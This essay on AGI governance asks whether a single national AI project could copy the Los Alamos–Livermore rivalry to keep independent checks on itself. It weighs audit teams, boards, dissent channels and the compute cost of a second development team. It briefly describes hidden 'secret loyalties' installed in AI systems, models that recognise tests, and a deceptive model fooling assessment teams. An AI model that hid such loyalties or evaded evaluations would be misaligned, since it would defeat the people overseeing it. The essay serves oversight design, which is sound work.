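Hadshar and Davidson worry most about power. With only one project, fewer people outside it would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Their example is a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. It would probably be easier to install one undetected if no independent team could build and examine similar systems. Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but they stress that this is very uncertain and that how well a project is designed matters more than the number of projects.

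A rival team inside the project would supply some of the missing expertise. But Hadshar and Davidson argue that internal checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The weapons laboratories are partial evidence against this, because keeping Livermore was also a matter of policy, and that policy survived the proposals of 1995 and 2005. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop an AGI project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. That question never arose for the laboratories, because neither controlled the weapons it designed.

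### Which safeguards would act like a rival?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a single project safer, based partly on interviews with experts, but takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. The table compares the main internal checks with the arrangements at the weapons laboratories.

| Safeguard | What it would do | Nearest equivalent at the weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|
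| Separate safety teams | Each pursues a different way of making AI safe | Parallel design work |
| Risk monitoring team | Estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | INWAP, though without models of its own |
| Internal audit team | Looks for weaknesses in the project's safety methods | Red team |
| Dissent channel | Lets a panel rule on an employee's concern | None described in the public accounts |
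| Board | Approves or blocks training and internal use of models | None; reviewers have no veto |

The separate safety teams look most like rival laboratories, but they would not check one another. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one team for each research approach because nobody knows which will succeed. This protects the project against overlooking a good idea, as design competition did in the Cold War. But if one team wrongly concluded that it had trained a model to be honest, the others would be busy with different methods and would have no particular reason to repeat its experiment. The proposal also lets teams merge if one approach looks especially promising, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable.

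The risk monitoring team is closer to a rival. It would make its own estimate of the danger before the project trained or deployed a model, and it would have no safety method to defend. The idea comes from a long debate about regulating chemicals. A 1983 National Research Council report warned that people who both measure a risk and decide what to do about it may let the decision distort the measurement. The report did not recommend separate staff for the two jobs, but Hastings-Woodhouse does, because of the stakes and the geopolitical pressure. The team would still have a weak basis for its estimates, since experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and it would depend on other people's tests.

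The audit team is plainly an inspector. A Special Inspector General with legal power to demand records could lead it. It is modelled on an existing group at Anthropic that tries to show how the company's safety methods could fail. The auditors would criticise safety methods but would not build an alternative to compare them with.

A dissent channel helps someone who has already noticed a problem, but it does not give anybody the job of looking for problems. Three people, preferably outside the employee's chain of command, would hear the complaint. A representative could present it to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could also appeal. Roy Woodruff could have used a channel like this when Livermore's director discouraged his letters about the X-ray laser.

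The board would be more powerful than any reviewer in the weapons programme. Congress would create it, and its technical experts would have the same access to people and data centres as the project's own contractors. Before each major stage, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The board could refuse to let them proceed, and the riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority.

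But the board can judge only the evidence it receives, and most of it would come from developers who want permission to continue. A second technical team would therefore be especially useful. If the teams disagreed, the board could halt the work until they found out why.

### What would carry over from the laboratories?

The National Academies attributed the success of the Cold War rivalry to several conditions, including equally competent teams, different technical approaches and nuclear tests that settled arguments. An AGI project could reproduce some of the laboratories' features more easily than others.

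Two teams could easily start out equally competent. Livermore opened with beginners, but a project formed from existing AI companies would have plenty of experts for both teams. Keeping the teams equal would be harder. If AI systems did much of the research, the team with the better model would also have the better researchers, so a small lead could grow.

Separate sites and budgets would protect a second AGI team less than they protect the weapons laboratories. Nobody can move Livermore's laser to New Mexico, and both laboratories have politicians who defend local jobs. Computing power would be an AGI project's most valuable resource, and a manager could reassign it from one team to the other almost at once. Congress could reserve a share for each team by law. Under MacAskill's plan, half the data centres would be outside the United States, so the project could put the second team in another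 member country, whose government would have a reason to protect it.

Getting two teams in one project to use different methods would take deliberate effort, because both would probably start with similar chips and training data and the same published research. Managers could copy the rule that stopped Livermore from duplicating Los Alamos designs, and forbid the second team from using the first team's training methods. This might make the second team's models worse, at least for a while. The two teams' models might also still make similar mistakes, since models from separate companies already often choose the same wrong answer.

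A single project's clearest advantage over today's companies is full access to data, because two teams with one owner would have no commercial secrets to keep from each other. They would still need to keep some secrets for security, since each additional person with access to a model's weights could steal them.

A statute would be enough to require that two AI teams' findings reach Congress unaltered. Congress already has this rule for the laboratory directors' reports. Hastings-Woodhouse points to another precedent, the twice-yearly reports of the Pentagon's inspector general, which go to Congress and then to the public, without any material that could harm national security. Protecting individual critics would take more work. The existing law for contractors covers someone who reveals "a substantial and specific danger", but an AI researcher may have good reason to worry without being able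 to specify the danger.

An AGI project would have no good equivalent of the weapons laboratories' archive of real nuclear tests. AI developers have far more test results than weapons designers ever did, and they can rerun old models at any time. But models may recognise a test, and results from weaker models can't show how a much more capable one will behave. The project could at least build a practice collection of models with planted flaws, as Anthropic did for its auditing experiment, and measure how many of the flaws each team finds.

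A long separate history may be the hardest feature to reproduce. Los Alamos and Livermore had forty years of separate tests and failures before they had to rely on each other's judgement. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicts that companies will build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. A new team could hardly develop its own tradition that quickly. MacAskill proposes that the project hire "one or more companies", such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It could save years by hiring two and preserving their existing differences, keeping their staff, software and training methods separate.

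### Three ways to organise the checking

An AGI project could have two complete development teams, one development team with two assessment teams, or one development team with an outside reviewer.

| | Two development teams | Two assessment teams | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Each team trains its own | One, which both teams test separately | One, which an outside body examines |
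| Nearest precedent | Los Alamos and Livermore | The double evaluation of the W76 warhead | JASON or METR |
| Share of computing power | Half for each development team | Perhaps 10 per cent for the assessors | Very little |
| Main advantage | Can reveal a flaw caused by one team's training choices | Full access at modest cost | Does not answer to the project's leader |
| Main weakness | May revive racing | One deceptive model could fool both | May lack access or skill |

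A project with two development teams can compare their models as well as their opinions. If one model regularly overlooked a certain kind of security flaw in code and the other did not, researchers could look for the cause in how the teams had trained them. And if the project's leader learned that one model was untrustworthy, they could switch to the other instead of having to stop work or take the risk of using it.

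With two assessment teams, the project would give up the spare but keep most of its computing power together. Each team would write its own tests and examine the model's internals with its own tools, and neither would see the other's results until both had finished. The assessors would also need to train smaller models themselves, or they would gradually lose the skills of the people whose work they were judging, as retired Livermore designers would have under the Galvin plan. The teams could catch each other's bad tests and careless interpretations, but they would be less likely to catch a mistake in the basic training method, because neither would have tried a different one.

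An outside reviewer is the only one of the three whose salary and career need not depend on the project's leader. But a single project might recruit or draft most of the companies' staff, leaving few qualified outsiders. As a partial remedy, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the project share models close to its best with private companies, which could adapt them and sell access. The companies' engineers would then keep some of the knowledge needed to criticise the project.

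#### The price of a second development team

A second development team costs computing power, which developers can partly replace with better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, the time it takes to make up for losing half the computing power is

months lost = 12 × log 2 / log *g*

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate it doubles in 4.6 months, so each of two equal teams would reach a given level of ability about 4.6 months later than one team with all the chips. This delay depends heavily on the growth estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older figure of about threefold. Ho and colleagues also tried another method, which gave a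 range of twofold to 400-fold with a median of about tenfold, but they considered it unreliable.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Delay from halving the computing power |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months |

The calculation assumes that ability depends only on computing power multiplied by efficiency, and that each team improves its methods as fast as the undivided project would have. The second assumption is optimistic, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, and each team would also have only half the staff. If each team's efficiency grew fivefold a year instead of sixfold, the teams would be 5.9 months behind the undivided project after one year and 7.1 months after two. They could reduce the delay by sharing discoveries, but then they would also share any mistakes in them.

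An unequal split would delay the leading team less. If it kept 80 per cent of the computing power, it would lose only about six weeks, but the smaller team would be around nine months behind it. The smaller team could still criticise the larger team's work, but it would have no experience of training a model as capable as the one under review. Two assessment teams with 5 per cent of the computing power each would delay development by only about three weeks.

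How much a 4.6-month delay matters depends on the size of the project's lead. Ho and colleagues thought that the leading developers were probably only a few months apart, so a delay that long could erase a narrow lead over China. MacAskill wants a large lead so that the project has time to slow down, and a second team would be a reasonable use of that time.

The delay also disappears when each team is compared with one of today's companies. If three equal companies merged and then split into two teams, each team would have 50% more computing power than one company has now. If computing power grows sixfold a year, that puts each team 2.7 months ahead of where a single company would have been. However, a full second AI team would take half of the project's computing power, its most important resource, whereas Livermore accounts for about a tenth of US nuclear weapons spending.

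### Could the rivalry survive under one leader?

The best evidence that a single AGI project could create this rivalry internally is that Los Alamos criticized Livermore's X-ray laser even though the two laboratories had the same owner, main customer and contractor.

The Manhattan Project also shows that one leader will pay for two approaches when failure would be disastrous. It pursued two bomb designs and, according to the National Academies, also duplicated work on making the nuclear materials and producing the weapons. But the second design was mainly insurance in case the first failed, so the project is weaker evidence that one team under a single leader will criticise another's conclusions. The four physicists who advised the government on using the bomb against Japan had no binding powers, and many of the project's scientists disagreed with them.

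The most serious objection is that both teams would have the same leader. That leader would always be tempted to merge them, which would save money and let the best people work together. Sandia's two sites once reviewed each other's weapons work, and now they share it. A second team would also be little protection if the leader were the problem, since a leader who wanted to install a secret loyalty could give both teams the same order. It would help if the second team's director reported to the board or to Congress and could not be dismissed by the project's leader.

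Managers would also want the second team to start from the first team's model. The longest and most expensive stage of training gives a model its general knowledge, and repeating it would look wasteful. But if both teams adapted the same model, both versions would contain any flaw from that stage. Even Livermore borrowed a Los Alamos primary for its first successful small hydrogen bomb.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that if AI made research thirty times faster, people would need at least thirty times as many hours to review it, and wants a hard limit on the speed-up. Without a limit, the teams would probably hand much of the reviewing to AI. A copy of the model under review would add little, since it would tend to make the same mistakes. Two development teams would at least have two different models, and each team could use its own to review the other's. People would still have to investigate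 the disagreements, but that is a much smaller job than checking everything.

The last objection is that rivalry could bring back the racing that a single project was supposed to end. A team that expected to lose its chips if its model came second would have a strong reason to rush its safety tests. The weapons laboratories avoided the worst of this because the loser of a design competition usually kept its budget. An AGI project could guarantee each team's computing power for several years, regardless of whose model the project used. It could also reward each team for finding serious faults in the other's model. Researchers would still want to be first, so some racing would remain, but the project's leader could slow both teams with one order, more easily than any government could slow several companies.

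### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Gibbons, who studies nuclear policy, thinks comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that they are useful as a warning against giving one person too much power. Only the President can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when someone launches it, whereas a released AI model can cause harm later, depending on how people use it.

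A warhead has one purpose and a ranked list of requirements, so when Livermore reviews a Los Alamos design, it knows what the design is supposed to do. Nobody can write such a list for a general AI model. Two excellent internal teams might agree that a model was safe and still miss a dangerous use that users found within a week. Warheads also stay in service for decades, and the laboratories assess them once a year, but developers replace their models much more often, and a capable model could be dangerous during training.

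Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object mainly to the secrecy. They argue that a closed, military project would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it was public and civilian. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of US national income a year, or some $100 billion today. Their project would fund research into alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in case the whole industry had chosen the wrong path. This would protect against a shared blind spot, the same benefit the National Academies saw in a second weapons laboratory, but outsiders could examine the work.

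*Plan A* goes much further. It recommends making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, under an agreement between the United States and China. A single project would then not need an internal rival like Livermore, because thousands of independent researchers could check its work. The plan depends on the two governments reaching that agreement, which happens in 2029 in the scenario, and trusting each other enough to give up secrecy. If governments thought the research too dangerous to publish, they would lose most of those outside critics, and an internal rival might be the only critic with full access.
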